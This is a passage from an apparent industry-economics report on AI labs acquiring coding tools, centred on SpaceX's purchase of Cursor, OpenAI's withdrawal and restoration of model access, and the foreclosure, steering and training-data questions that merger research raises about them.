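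The Chicago argument also assumes that the monopoly is permanent. A tool with millions of users can introduce them to a new lab's models or train a model of its own, as Cursor did with Composer while still paying Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab might buy such a tool or restrict its access to models to protect future model sales, even if this loses money now. The calculation with m and M misses this motive because it counts only current profits. This seems the most serious objection to the argument for coding tools, because programmers try new models in them.

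### What happened after vertical mergers elsewhere

The most detailed evidence comes from American television. Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied regional sports channels, which cable companies often own and competing satellite companies need, in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*. They used subscription, viewing and price data from 2000 to 2010 to estimate how much viewers valued each channel and how much companies with the same owner took account of each other's profits. They then simulated mergers and separations for 26 channels, with and without federal rules requiring owners to supply their competitors.

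With effective access rules, a merger cut cable prices by 1.2% on average and increased the number of households receiving the channel. Without the rules, owners cut off satellite competitors entirely in four of the 26 cases and charged them 18% more on average in the other 22. Even without the rules, the average merger benefited consumers, though the gains were close to zero in the four cases where the owner refused to supply its competitors.

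Two of these findings bear directly on coding tools. Charging rivals higher prices was far more common than refusing to supply them, so looking only for withdrawn models would miss most foreclosure. The efficiencies also survived the access rules, so firms obliged to supply rivals still had a reason to merge. However, the simulations left out investment, which is a serious omission for an industry that spends far more on building models than on serving customers.

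Microeconomic Insights' *Effects of vertical mergers in multichannel TV markets* lists four factors that made complete refusal more likely. Two correspond roughly to a high M relative to m and a high d. The other two are the owner being able to reach more of its rival's customers, above roughly 85% of households in the cable case, and there being fewer people without any subscription. A coding tool can reach almost any programmer by download, which favors refusal. But the market is still growing quickly, and a lab that supplies rival tools gains from the new users they attract.

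Mergers can also raise the price of some products while lowering others. *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms* (Luco and Marshall, 2020) studied the American soft-drink industry, where Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought bottlers that also handled other companies' brands. Prices fell on the drinks that no longer carried two margins and rose on the other companies' brands that the merged firms sold. Those prices rose because a bottler that earns more from its owner's cola is less worried about losing customers of other brands. Grok Build is in a similar position because it offers its owner's models beside those of competitors.

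*Vertical Integration and Foreclosure* (Boehm and Sonntag, 2021) examines, across many industries, what happens to a company when its supplier merges with its competitor. The supply relationship became more likely to break, and the company's sales fell substantially. Breaks were no more likely when a merger was announced or rumored in the press but never closed, which makes it harder to argue that the relationships were ending anyway. Sales fell less for companies that already had other suppliers. This is a reason for an independent coding tool to support several labs' models before it needs them.

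Barnett (2026) argues that AI developers mostly have such alternatives. He finds that they usually work with several large platforms on non-exclusive terms, which reduces the risk of foreclosure and gives them cheaper capital and computing. His evidence is mainly about model developers and the platforms that finance them, so it applies less to toolmakers, whose suppliers are also their competitors.

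Economists who have reviewed the literature disagree with the claim that vertical mergers are generally harmless. Beck and Scott Morton (2020), in *Evaluating the Evidence on Vertical Mergers*, counted 17 newer studies, of which 11 found some harm and 9 some benefit, so at least three found both. They also point out that authorities may block or deter the worst deals, which would make the mergers left to study look better than those a more lenient policy would allow. Lafontaine and Slade (2021), in *Presumptions in Vertical Mergers*, conclude that there is not enough evidence to presume anything about purely vertical deals.

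Most of these studies examine one merger at a time, but companies have been buying coding tools in quick succession. Hombert, Pouyet and Schutz (2020) show in theory how one merger can lead to others. As long as one supplier doesn't compete with its customers, it will sell to them cheaply. Once every supplier has bought a customer, prices to the remaining independents can rise, so companies that expect this have a reason to merge first. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all have coding tools now. The main remaining check on these suppliers is open models, such as the Moonshot model Cursor used to build Composer, provided they are good enough to replace a closed model.

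### Purchases that end a rival product

A company can also remove a competitor by buying it and closing its product. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) tested for this in the pharmaceutical industry, where public records show whether a drug project continues after its owner changes. The study followed more than 16,000 projects from over 4,000 companies and counted a purchase as overlapping when the buyer already had a drug that treated the same kind of illness in the same way.

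Drug projects bought by a company with a competing drug were 23.4% less likely to continue in development than projects bought by other companies. Before the purchases, the two groups had developed at similar rates. The drop occurred mainly where the buyer had few competitors or a patent with many years left, since a new drug would have reduced its profits most in those cases. Purchases of competing projects also clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the authorities.

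Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the result arose because buyers chose the best projects or moved staff and technology to better uses. Neither explained it, since the result held for companies with only one drug, and only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were meant to end a competing project. The overall effect on society is unclear, because the prospect of selling to an established company also encourages people to start new projects.

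The result does not transfer easily to software. In *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025) examined more than 1,000 purchases by eight large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. Patenting in the affected fields generally continued to rise afterwards, and other companies cited the acquired patents more often. But most of the acquired start-ups had no patents, so the study does not show whether their products survived. More than half of their employees had left within three years, which suggests that many buyers either did not want the staff or failed to keep them.

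SpaceX's purchase of Cursor does not look like a killer acquisition. SpaceX's own coding tool had few users, and closing Cursor would have destroyed about $4 billion a year in revenue. Anthropic's purchase of Stainless comes closer, because Anthropic decided to wind down the hosted products. But Stainless did not compete with Claude or Claude Code, so Anthropic, unlike a drug company making a killer acquisition, had no sales to protect from it. The closure affected OpenAI and Google as Stainless customers.

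## Model access withdrawn after a change of owner

Labs have withdrawn models from coding tools, or announced that they would, when a competitor bought the tool or seemed about to. Anthropic withdrew models from Windsurf in June 2025, while the press was reporting that OpenAI would buy the company. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of the editor closed, but cancelled the plan in December before any of its existing models had been removed.

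### Anthropic and Windsurf

The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf had no direct access to Claude 4 when Anthropic released it in May 2025, although Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have access. In early June, Windsurf announced that Anthropic was also cutting off nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for three older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its "Thinking" version. Anthropic had given less than a week's notice. Cognition, Windsurf's later owner, now hosts the announcement on its website as *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025).

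Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that run Anthropic's models, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice, so it rationed access. Paying subscribers kept the older Claude models, with a warning about short-term shortages. People on the free plan or a trial could use those models only by connecting their own Anthropic accounts, and everyone had to do the same to use Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf also cut its charge for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to help users through the shortage. It complained that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity it lost.

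Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, confirmed a few days later that the reported sale was the main reason Anthropic had cut Windsurf's access to Claude. He said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a competitor like OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also cited a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic was trying to relieve with new infrastructure from Amazon. *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (van Klinken, 2025) quotes him as saying that Anthropic preferred to serve customers who would be "sustainably" working with it in future.

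These two reasons reinforce each other. A lab with spare computing capacity loses revenue when it drops a customer, but a lab short of capacity can sell it to someone else, so even a small benefit can justify withdrawing a model. But the shortage does not explain why Anthropic singled out Windsurf, since Windsurf's competitors apparently received Claude 4 on the first day.

Later events also suggest that ownership was the deciding factor. OpenAI's bid lapsed in July, and Cognition announced on 14 July that it would buy Windsurf. Two days later, Windsurf told all its paying users that they had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have gained some capacity in those six weeks, but that would hardly explain the timing.

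OpenAI never owned Windsurf, and van Klinken observed at the time that Windsurf was still an independent company as far as outsiders knew. Windsurf lost much of its access to a leading model because of a purchase that did not happen, and it had to keep its customers through that period without OpenAI's money or models to compensate.

### What a change-of-control clause does

Anysphere survived its merger with SpaceX's shell company, so its supply contract with OpenAI would ordinarily have continued. A clause that only forbids transferring the contract to another company might not have helped OpenAI, because Anysphere had not transferred it.

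A change-of-control clause covers this gap. It usually gives one party a fixed period to end the contract after a defined event, such as a merger or the sale of more than half of the other party's voting shares. A supplier wants this protection when its willingness to deal depends on who the customer is. The buyer can ask the supplier to waive the right before the purchase closes. SpaceX had about two months to ask OpenAI for a waiver, between signing the merger agreement in June and completing the merger in August, but evidently did not get one.

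Anthropic probably did not use a change-of-control clause against Windsurf, since control had not changed. Their contract is not public, but a lab that can reduce a customer's capacity at a few days' notice does not need to wait for a sale. OpenAI's agreement gave Cursor more protection. OpenAI wrote that it had "a limited time window" to cancel after a change of control and that it was giving Cursor the maximum notice the contract provided.

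The dates suggest that the right to cancel lasted 90 days, since OpenAI proposed to end the supply on 12 November, exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase. If so, OpenAI had to choose by then between leaving and accepting SpaceX as a customer for the rest of the contract. It could presumably still have left later if SpaceX broke the terms, but a lab would find it hard to prove from outside that a customer had secretly trained a model on its answers. Even if OpenAI hoped to keep supplying Cursor, it had good reason to give notice first and negotiate afterwards.

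### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

OpenAI sent its notice to SpaceX on 28 August 2026. Cursor could keep offering its existing OpenAI models until 12 November, 76 days later, but would receive no new ones, including Astra, the more capable model that OpenAI was preparing to release. Programmers who wanted the latest models would have noticed a difference well before the shutoff date.

Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and by then an executive at SpaceX, replied that the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. He said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). He also said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, implying that most customers would barely notice the loss.

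That figure comes from an executive with a reason to reassure customers, and it could refer to requests, tokens or users. It is still plausible, because Cursor's pricing favors its own models and programmers could also choose Claude, Gemini or Grok. A year earlier, when GPT-5 launched, OpenAI had looked more important to Cursor. Truell said then that Cursor would make GPT-5 the default model in place of Claude, The Information reported. Either that default did not last or many users chose other models.

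If revenue followed traffic, 5% of Cursor's roughly $4 billion a year would be $200 million, part of which Cursor would keep. But some companies may have built their work around OpenAI's models, and they would have lost much more than 5% of what they used. The 5% also covers only the models available in August. Astra might have attracted many more users, so losing future models could have cost more than losing the existing ones.

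Constantin reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended the deadline instead of ending access. If OpenAI's right to cancel did expire that day, SpaceX presumably agreed to preserve it, because OpenAI would otherwise have given up its strongest bargaining position during the talks.

### What bring-your-own-key keeps and loses

In both cases, programmers could connect the editor to their own account with the lab. This works because the lab sells access to its models to the public through an API, and the editor needs only a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to charge.

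| | Model supplied by the toolmaker | Bring-your-own-key |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the lab | Toolmaker | Programmer or employer |
| Price of the model | Often negotiated privately | Lab's standard price |
| How the user pays | Subscription with some included usage, then metered charges | Metered charges from the first token |
| Whose contract governs use of the model | Toolmaker's | Account holder's |
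| Can the tool record the answers? | Yes | Yes |

A programmer keeps the editor, its settings and the chosen model, but loses mainly the allowance included in the subscription. The ten-call repair described earlier cost between 32 and 86 cents at Grok 4.6's prices, so a programmer who ran 200 such repairs a month would pay the lab between $64 and $172, on top of any subscription to the tool. IDC points out that the toolmaker also stops managing the choice of model, the routing of requests and the billing. A large company then has another supplier to approve, more keys to protect and a second bill to control.

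Sacra's *Bring Your Own Key IDEs* gives Cline and Aider as examples of tools that always use the bring-your-own-key arrangement. Their makers avoid reselling expensive model usage, and their users can see what each model costs. Cursor instead chose a default model for its subscribers and absorbed much of the cost, so bring-your-own-key would have been worse for most of its customers.

Direct contracts between a lab and each developer protect against copying less than they seem to, because the harness still receives every answer, whoever pays for it, and its owner could record them. IDC argues, however, that such contracts could make misuse easier to trace and punish. A lab could close one suspicious account without cutting off everyone else. Under a single contract with the toolmaker, it may have trouble telling a busy programmer from a system that is collecting training data.

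Bring-your-own-key access also depends on the lab's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI both left this route open, probably because it did them little harm and spared developers. A lab could shut out a tool completely by refusing to let its standard accounts be used there, but it would then be turning away its own paying customers.

### Why OpenAI gave notice

OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It cited Twitter's breach of its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. IDC says the violation was using OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. IDC notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models, so the concern was what its new owner might do.

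SpaceX also had an immediate use for such data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI unit in July. Cursor was therefore helping to train a competitor to the OpenAI models it offered. Cursor is so large that even 5% of its traffic would contain many examples of a model planning a change, running tests and correcting its mistakes.

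The long notice period may still be consistent with this concern. SpaceX could have copied plenty of answers in 76 days, but any developer with an account could already use the older models, and a company that copies a model gains most from the strongest one. OpenAI withheld Astra from the start, as a lab worried about copying would do if it also wanted to spare developers a sudden cutoff.

Safety concerns could also explain why OpenAI held back Astra. OpenAI wrote that advancing capabilities gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used the model, and in the notice it linked Astra's name to a page about critical cyber capabilities. A model that can find serious security flaws may require closer checks on who uses it, and those checks are harder when users reach the model through another company. Such concerns would not explain why OpenAI wanted to withdraw models it was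 selling freely elsewhere.

Commercial rivalry is another possible motive for OpenAI, though a less public one. IDC argues that OpenAI was willing to lose some revenue from Cursor to strengthen Codex. But OpenAI kept supplying Cursor after it began selling Codex, and withdrew access only when Cursor changed owners. If Truell's figure was roughly right, OpenAI also had few users to gain in the short run.

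Rivalry between models matters more here than rivalry between editors. Copying hurts OpenAI mainly because SpaceX sells a competing model, so distrust and commercial interest are both reasons to withdraw access. Cursor already competed with OpenAI when it was independent and trained Composer, but it was a much smaller competitor than a company with Grok and its own supercomputers.

The feud between Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is harder to isolate as a factor in the decision. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion and that a jury found against him because he had filed too late. Musk responded to the Cursor notice by writing "I couldn't care less" and calling Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "untrustworthy". OpenAI's account of its decision refers to "Elon Musk's companies", so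 the history of the feud is also the evidence for its distrust. Beam AI reports that Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI insisted the decision came down to trust.

Despite the feud and Musk's statement that he would appeal, the companies reached a settlement within about three months. The feud may have made OpenAI quicker to assume the worst, or less willing to settle privately before its notice became public. The evidence best fits the explanation that OpenAI feared copying by a direct competitor and its right to cancel was about to expire. The safety concern probably explains the early restriction on Astra, and any gain to Codex was a side benefit.

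### Why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor

Shah and Kalia report that, hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to devote more computing power to Claude in Cursor. This is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's earlier remark about Windsurf that selling Claude to OpenAI would be odd, since selling it to the maker of Grok should be odd as well.

Anthropic's reliance on SpaceX's computers may explain part of the difference. Anthropic probably also had more revenue at stake with Cursor, because Cursor had grown much larger than Windsurf was when Anthropic reduced Windsurf's access, and its users had long relied heavily on Claude.

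OpenAI's departure also gave Anthropic more reason to stay. Programmers who lost GPT models in Cursor could switch to Claude in the same menu, and Anthropic would be paid for that work without having to persuade anyone to change editors. The gain would have been modest if only 5% of the traffic needed a new model. If Anthropic had also left, SpaceX would have had a strong reason to invest more in Grok and move more of its users to it.

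IDC expected the withdrawal to make Cursor more dependent on Anthropic, which would have strengthened Anthropic's position in later negotiations over prices or access and given it another reason to keep supplying the editor. But Brown's public promise does not establish how long Anthropic must do so or whether its own contract has a change-of-control clause.

### The agreement of 2 December

SpaceX announced on 2 December that Grok Build, which it had renamed from Cursor two days earlier, would offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI confirmed the agreement minutes later and said it would bring Astra to more developers and businesses. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) describes the deal as a reversal of the plan to wind down the contract. The deal gave Cursor's users more than they had before August, because it included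 Astra, which OpenAI had held back.

OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on how customers may use its models and their outputs, and that "important technical progress" by both companies had made the agreement possible. Neither company has described the protections. They could include limits on how long SpaceX stores OpenAI's answers, a barrier between those answers and the data that trains Grok, or a way for OpenAI to detect bulk collection. Each would address the fear of copying, which supports the view that this fear was real. But companies also like to explain commercial compromises in technical terms, and without details outsiders cannot tell how much the protections add to the old contract.

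The reversal shows that OpenAI's objection to SpaceX was negotiable, since SpaceX kept access to the models without having to sell Cursor or stop developing Grok. It also suggests that OpenAI's main aim was not to keep Astra exclusive to its own tools, because OpenAI gave the model to a direct competitor of Codex.

It is weaker evidence that the threat did no harm. For about three months, OpenAI's policy was to withhold new models from the editor, and customers had to plan for a shutoff that did not happen. Some may have moved their work elsewhere or opened their own API accounts. SpaceX and OpenAI may know how many did but have not published the numbers.

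A smaller toolmaker may not get the same result. SpaceX is a large company with its own models, a popular editor and the resources to negotiate for months. Windsurf offered to pay for Claude but still had to wait for access until OpenAI's bid had collapsed. The published statements do not give the length of the new agreement, the price SpaceX pays or the conditions under which OpenAI may end it. The price is especially important because a lab can get better terms by threatening to withdraw access, without doing so.

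## Product changes after a purchase

After the agreement of 2 December, Grok Build offered more of OpenAI's models than Cursor had before the sale. But few programmers choose a model for every request, and the tool's owner decides which model handles the rest, so it can move a good deal of work to its own models without removing any others.

### Steering without removing anything

The simplest method is to set the default, the model a tool uses until the programmer picks another. Cursor's everyday default was already its own model, Composer 2.5, in June, before SpaceX owned the company, according to Token Plan's *Cursor*, a page that compares subscriptions. SpaceX's own terminal tool defaulted to Grok 4.5 in July, according to the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI, the trading name of SpaceX's AI unit. Defaults do not always last or keep users on a model. Cursor said in 2025 that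 it would make GPT-5 the default, and a year later it said OpenAI's share of its traffic was about 5%.

Automatic routing goes further because software picks the model for each request. Cursor launched a new router on 22 July 2026. It classifies each request by type and difficulty, and the user chooses only a goal: Cost, Balance or Intelligence. According to Cursor's *Changelog*, the router is on by default for Teams plans, and the name of the chosen model is hidden by default. Administrators can block individual models, but the router does not work unless they enable Grok 4.5, so a company that distrusts SpaceX has to accept Grok or give up the router. Cursor says the router needs a powerful, inexpensive model for requests that do not go to other frontier models, but this does not explain why that model must be Grok.

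Outsiders cannot tell how much work the router sends to Grok. Cursor's staff wrote in the forum thread *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?* that they keep no separate public list of the models in use and do not share the step-by-step routing method. Cursor's pages are also inconsistent about which models Intelligence mode can use. A help page describes it as picking among "first-party models", while *Models & Pricing* describes both Balance and Intelligence as choosing between Cursor's models and other companies'.

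Cursor's pricing for routing gives SpaceX a reason to favor Grok. A request in Cost mode uses up the customer's allowance for Cursor's own models, whichever model answers it. If the router sends that request to Claude, SpaceX pays Anthropic and collects nothing extra from the customer. In the other two modes, the customer pays separately for a rival's model, so the conflict of interest is smaller. By late November, Cost mode was the only mode Cursor offered to individual subscribers on its new plans.

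Routing can still be good for customers. O'Keefe and Volkov report in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* that the router's Intelligence mode satisfied users more than Anthropic's Fable did, at 68% lower cost. They work for Cursor and measured satisfaction among its own users, so the result needs outside confirmation. Hiding the model's name may make such a comparison fairer, since users cannot rate a model by its reputation, but it also keeps them from noticing whether the router favors some models.

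Microsoft's GitHub Copilot has a setting that chooses a model automatically. Users can hover over a response to see which model wrote it, and paid subscribers get a 10% discount for using the setting, according to GitHub's *Copilot auto model selection is generally available in JetBrains IDEs* (2026). In March, the setting chose among models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

An owner can also give its own models an early advantage. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 reached every Cursor plan on 8 July, the day of its release. The model was not yet available in the European Union. Cursor doubled subscribers' included usage of it for the first week. SpaceX also sold the model through its own developer console that day, so rival tools did not have to wait for it.

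### Fitting the model to the tool

A less visible form of steering happens during training. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in a simulated version of Cursor's own harness, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Rival models do not get this training unless their makers arrange it.

The Grok 4.5 model card contains a rough test of how much the harness matters. It gives results for two versions of DeepSWE, a benchmark on which models fix problems in software projects. Each model ran in its own maker's harness in the first version, and the models shared one simple harness in the second.

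| Model | Solved in its maker's harness (v1.0) | Solved in a shared harness (v1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 66.1% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | 53.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 59.0% |

Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 by about six points in the first version and lost to it by six in the second. The benchmark changed along with the harness, so the harness may not explain the whole reversal. But the other three models improved by about three or four points, so a general increase in difficulty is unlikely to explain it. Grok seems to have depended more on its own harness than the other models did.

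This makes it hard to tell favoritism from good engineering. If Claude does worse than Grok in Grok Build, SpaceX may have neglected Claude, or it may only have trained Grok well for its own product. The renamed terminal tool offers some evidence against neglect. After the purchase, SpaceX moved it to Cursor's harness and added models from Anthropic and Google and several open models, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

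Finally, the owner decides what its engineers work on. When the deal closed, Cursor announced that its team would join SpaceX's AI unit and improve Grok Build, Grok Bot, the Grok API and Cursor (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). Neither company has published how many people work on each product, but the release record suggests that Grok took priority. In July, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* promised new models of Composer 2.5's smaller size. By late November, Cursor listed three larger Grok models and still only Composer 2.5 from the smaller family, though a successor may simply have taken longer to train.

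### Cursor from June to December

Cursor changed how it treats models more than which models it offers. The right-hand column describes the plans new customers have bought since 12 October. Existing subscribers could keep their old plans.

| | June 2026 | Late November 2026, new plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's own models | Composer 2.5 | Composer 2.5; Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, made with SpaceX |
| Other companies' models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others |
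| Usage included in paid plans | Cursor's models, plus an allowance for others from the Pro plan upward | Cursor's models only |
| Where other companies' models are available | Paid plans from Pro upward | Paid plans except Plus, the cheapest |

The most important change, in the third row, is that using an outside model now adds to a new customer's bill from the first request, which pushes people toward Grok more strongly than a default setting does. The cheapest new plan also leaves out bring-your-own-key access, so its subscribers cannot use Claude in the editor even by paying Anthropic themselves.

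OpenAI's place on the list was uncertain for several weeks because it planned to stop supplying its models. On 1 December, *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the models had disappeared from the documented list, while AlternativeTo reported that customers still had temporary access. The new agreement came a day later.

SpaceX and Cursor released Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August, two days before the acquisition closed. They therefore developed both models under the April compute agreement, while Cursor still had its own shareholders. A supply contract was enough to produce the models, although SpaceX might not have offered the same terms without its option to buy Cursor.

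Grok 4.7 came out by late November. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that it has the same price and speed as Grok 4.6, and that the companies trained it for longer on a larger base model. It scored 46.3% on Cursor's own coding benchmark, up from 40.4% for Grok 4.6, and 37.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long tasks in a terminal, up from 20.3%. Cursor also reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored higher on both, at 51.8% and 57.9%.

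Cursor has a conflict of interest when it tests models because it now sells some of them. In July it disclosed that an old copy of its codebase had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on Cursor's benchmark. Cursor left that result out of its comparison and said it had removed the data for future models. Since outsiders had no easy way to find the error, customers choosing between models should give more weight to independent tests.

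When SpaceX renamed the editor on 30 November, it told users that their existing agent sessions and other companies' models would work as before. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) also notes that the product kept its agent harness. Teams that call the agent from Slack, GitHub or similar services by writing "@Cursor" should write "@Build" instead from 7 December. Cornelißen notes that the announcement did not specify what happens to the old mention after that.

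The renaming came with a rewritten window for managing agents, which no longer depends on Microsoft's VS Code editor. SpaceX says the new window responds three times as fast and can run dozens or even hundreds of agents in parallel. According to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a small team used Grok Build's own agents to finish the rewrite in weeks rather than the expected months. These are the company's own figures, and the window is still in public testing.

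Cursor's customers did not leave in large numbers right after the purchase. 凤凰网 reports that Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million between the closing on 14 August and the end of September, an annual rate of about $4.6 billion, up from the $4 billion reported for June. This was before the new plans and the new name, so the figures don't show how customers responded to either.

When the sale closed, Cursor predicted that access to SpaceX's computers would bring customers more capable models at lower cost. Grok 4.7 fits the prediction of more capable models, but it did not lower the price. SpaceX plans to add 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, about ten times what it had in the spring.

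### Usage data as training material

A coding tool records the whole process of writing a program, which the finished code on a public website rarely shows. For example, an agent repairing a login page might edit the wrong file and fail a test, then pass after the programmer names the right file. The record would contain the mistake, the correction and the passing test.

Cursor contributed a lot of this data to Grok 4.5. Cursor's announcement describes "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" covering how developers work and how agents use their tools. In the SpaceX model card, this source appears only in a footnote, as "supplemental training using anonymized Cursor workflow data". The two descriptions are compatible, since supplemental training can use a very large amount of data.

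Grok was trained on Cursor data before SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor. On 25 May, according to Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium*, Musk announced that a new Grok model had finished its main training. His post, which Backlist copied, added that "a lot of Cursor data was added in supplementary training" and that more was to come.

That is hard to reconcile with what Cursor had told customers. In its February listing in the Slack app directory, Cursor said it might store code data when Privacy Mode was off, but "never for third-party training". xAI was still a third party in May. However, Cursor's privacy policy that month allowed training on users' material if they had explicitly agreed, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. Cursor may have relied on such consent, or regarded a jointly trained model as its own. When it announced Grok 4.5, it did not explain which users' data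 it had used.

The current terms also depend on Privacy Mode. When it is on, Cursor does not train on customer data, and its suppliers agree not to store or train on that data, though they may keep material that triggers an abuse check. When it is off, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to use code, prompts and editing actions to "train our models". ConductAtlas found the same words in the version of 3 September, after the sale, but they now cover more in practice because "our models" include Grok.

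Cursor did change other parts of the page on 15 July (ConductAtlas, 2026). It added SpaceX's AI unit to the suppliers whose data policies users should read. It also deleted a statement that it might share prompts with a model's maker when a user selected that model, along with an exemption for accounts opened before 15 October 2025. It is unclear from the new text whether Cursor stopped this sharing or only stopped describing it.

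In June, Penn's *Warning* (2026) urged people without business contracts to have their data deleted before the deal closed, because Penn found Cursor's privacy terms much stronger than xAI's. He was predicting what would happen under the new owner. By September Cursor had not replaced its main promise about Privacy Mode, and Cornelißen reported in December that the setting was on by default for teams. Individuals who leave it off have the most reason for concern.

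GitHub made a comparable change without changing owners. In March it allowed its affiliates, including Microsoft, to develop AI with data it shares with them, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The update did not affect Copilot's business plans, and GitHub says a user's opt-out from training still applies when an affiliate receives the data.

Usage data also matters to the labs that supply the tool's models, since it contains those models' answers. Cursor did not say in its announcement whether it had removed these answers before training Grok. OpenAI had feared that they would be used for that training. According to Cursor's terms, requests made with a user's own key also pass through its servers.

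### Bun, Stainless and Astral

Labs have also bought programming tools that contain no AI model but that their competitors use. The owner's maintenance and release decisions then affect those competitors.

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, depends on it, and so did OpenCode, a competing agent, when Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Anthropic promised to keep Bun open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. It had kept that promise as of May 2026, according to *Why Pay Hundreds of Millions for Open Source*, an essay on these purchases.

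The essay argues that Bun's development had nevertheless shifted sharply toward Claude Code, citing image processing, experimental support for a newer web protocol and faster testing. These examples are weak evidence because other JavaScript programmers could use all three features.

A larger change came in May, when Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, published a guide to moving the code from Zig, a little-used language, to Rust. Four days later the team merged more than a million lines of Rust, mostly written by AI agents. According to the essay, the rewrite fixed long-standing memory leaks. It also ended Bun's dependence on Zig, whose project bans AI-written contributions. Outside users gained a more reliable program but had to trust code that no person could have read line by line in four days.

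Anthropic's purchase of Stainless affected competitors more quickly. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Cloudflare used Stainless's service, which generated API libraries and updated them whenever the API changed. OpenAI's release scripts also sent new builds of one library to a Stainless server. Anthropic decided to close Stainless's hosted products, which ends the automatic updates.

Stainless's customers could switch to alternatives such as the commercial services Fern and Speakeasy or the free OpenAPI Generator, which supports more than 50 languages. A large lab can use one of these or write its own, so the closure probably caused Anthropic's main competitors some months of inconvenience at most. It is likely to be harder on smaller customers with few engineers. Abdullahi also quotes Anthropic as saying it bought Stainless to improve Claude's ability to connect to data and tools.

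Astral makes uv, which installs and manages Python packages, and Ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes. Programmers download uv more than 126 million times a month, according to the essay. Anthropic's users also rely on uv, since the Python library for MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside software, recommends it. When OpenAI announced the purchase in March, it said it planned to support Astral's open-source products after the deal closed. The essay describes the deal as complete, but other reports in March and May did not.

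So far, harm from Astral's sale is only predicted. OpenAI could make uv work better with Codex than with Claude Code, or move uv's engineers to other projects. OpenAI would lose something by doing either, because Python programmers who use ChatGPT and Codex also depend on uv.

### What the right to fork protects

An open-source licence limits what an owner can do to these tools. If the owner neglects a tool or changes it too much to suit its own products, others can fork the project, which means copying the code and developing it separately. The owner can put a new licence on later versions, but it cannot withdraw permission for versions already released. In 2024 Redis, a company that makes database software, adopted a more restrictive licence. Amazon, Google and others soon backed a fork called Valkey, and in 2025 Redis offered an open-source licence again.

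That check is strongest when large users are willing to pay for a fork, which needs people to fix security flaws, support new computers and decide what to build next. The essay on open-source purchases argues that buying Bun gave Anthropic the original team, control of the project's direction and assurance that a competitor would not buy it first, none of which Anthropic could have gained by copying the code. It also argues that an outside group probably could not have carried out the move to Rust. But if AI agents wrote most of that code, they should also make it cheaper for others to maintain a fork, and competing labs have the agents and the money to try.

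The right to fork does not cover a hosted service. Stainless's customers could change the libraries it had generated, but they could not run the generator. Even a successful fork can depend on the original company's services. Cursor began as a fork of VS Code, and in 2025 Microsoft's C and C++ extension stopped working in it. VS Code's open-source licence did not cover the extension, so Cursor had to switch to substitutes.

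SpaceX released the original Grok Build terminal tool under the Apache 2.0 licence on 15 July, and Amplifying notes that anyone can run that version with their own model for free. The licence covers only the code published then. It does not require SpaceX to release the Cursor harness that has since replaced that tool, or the usage data that helped train Grok.

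## Prices and bundling

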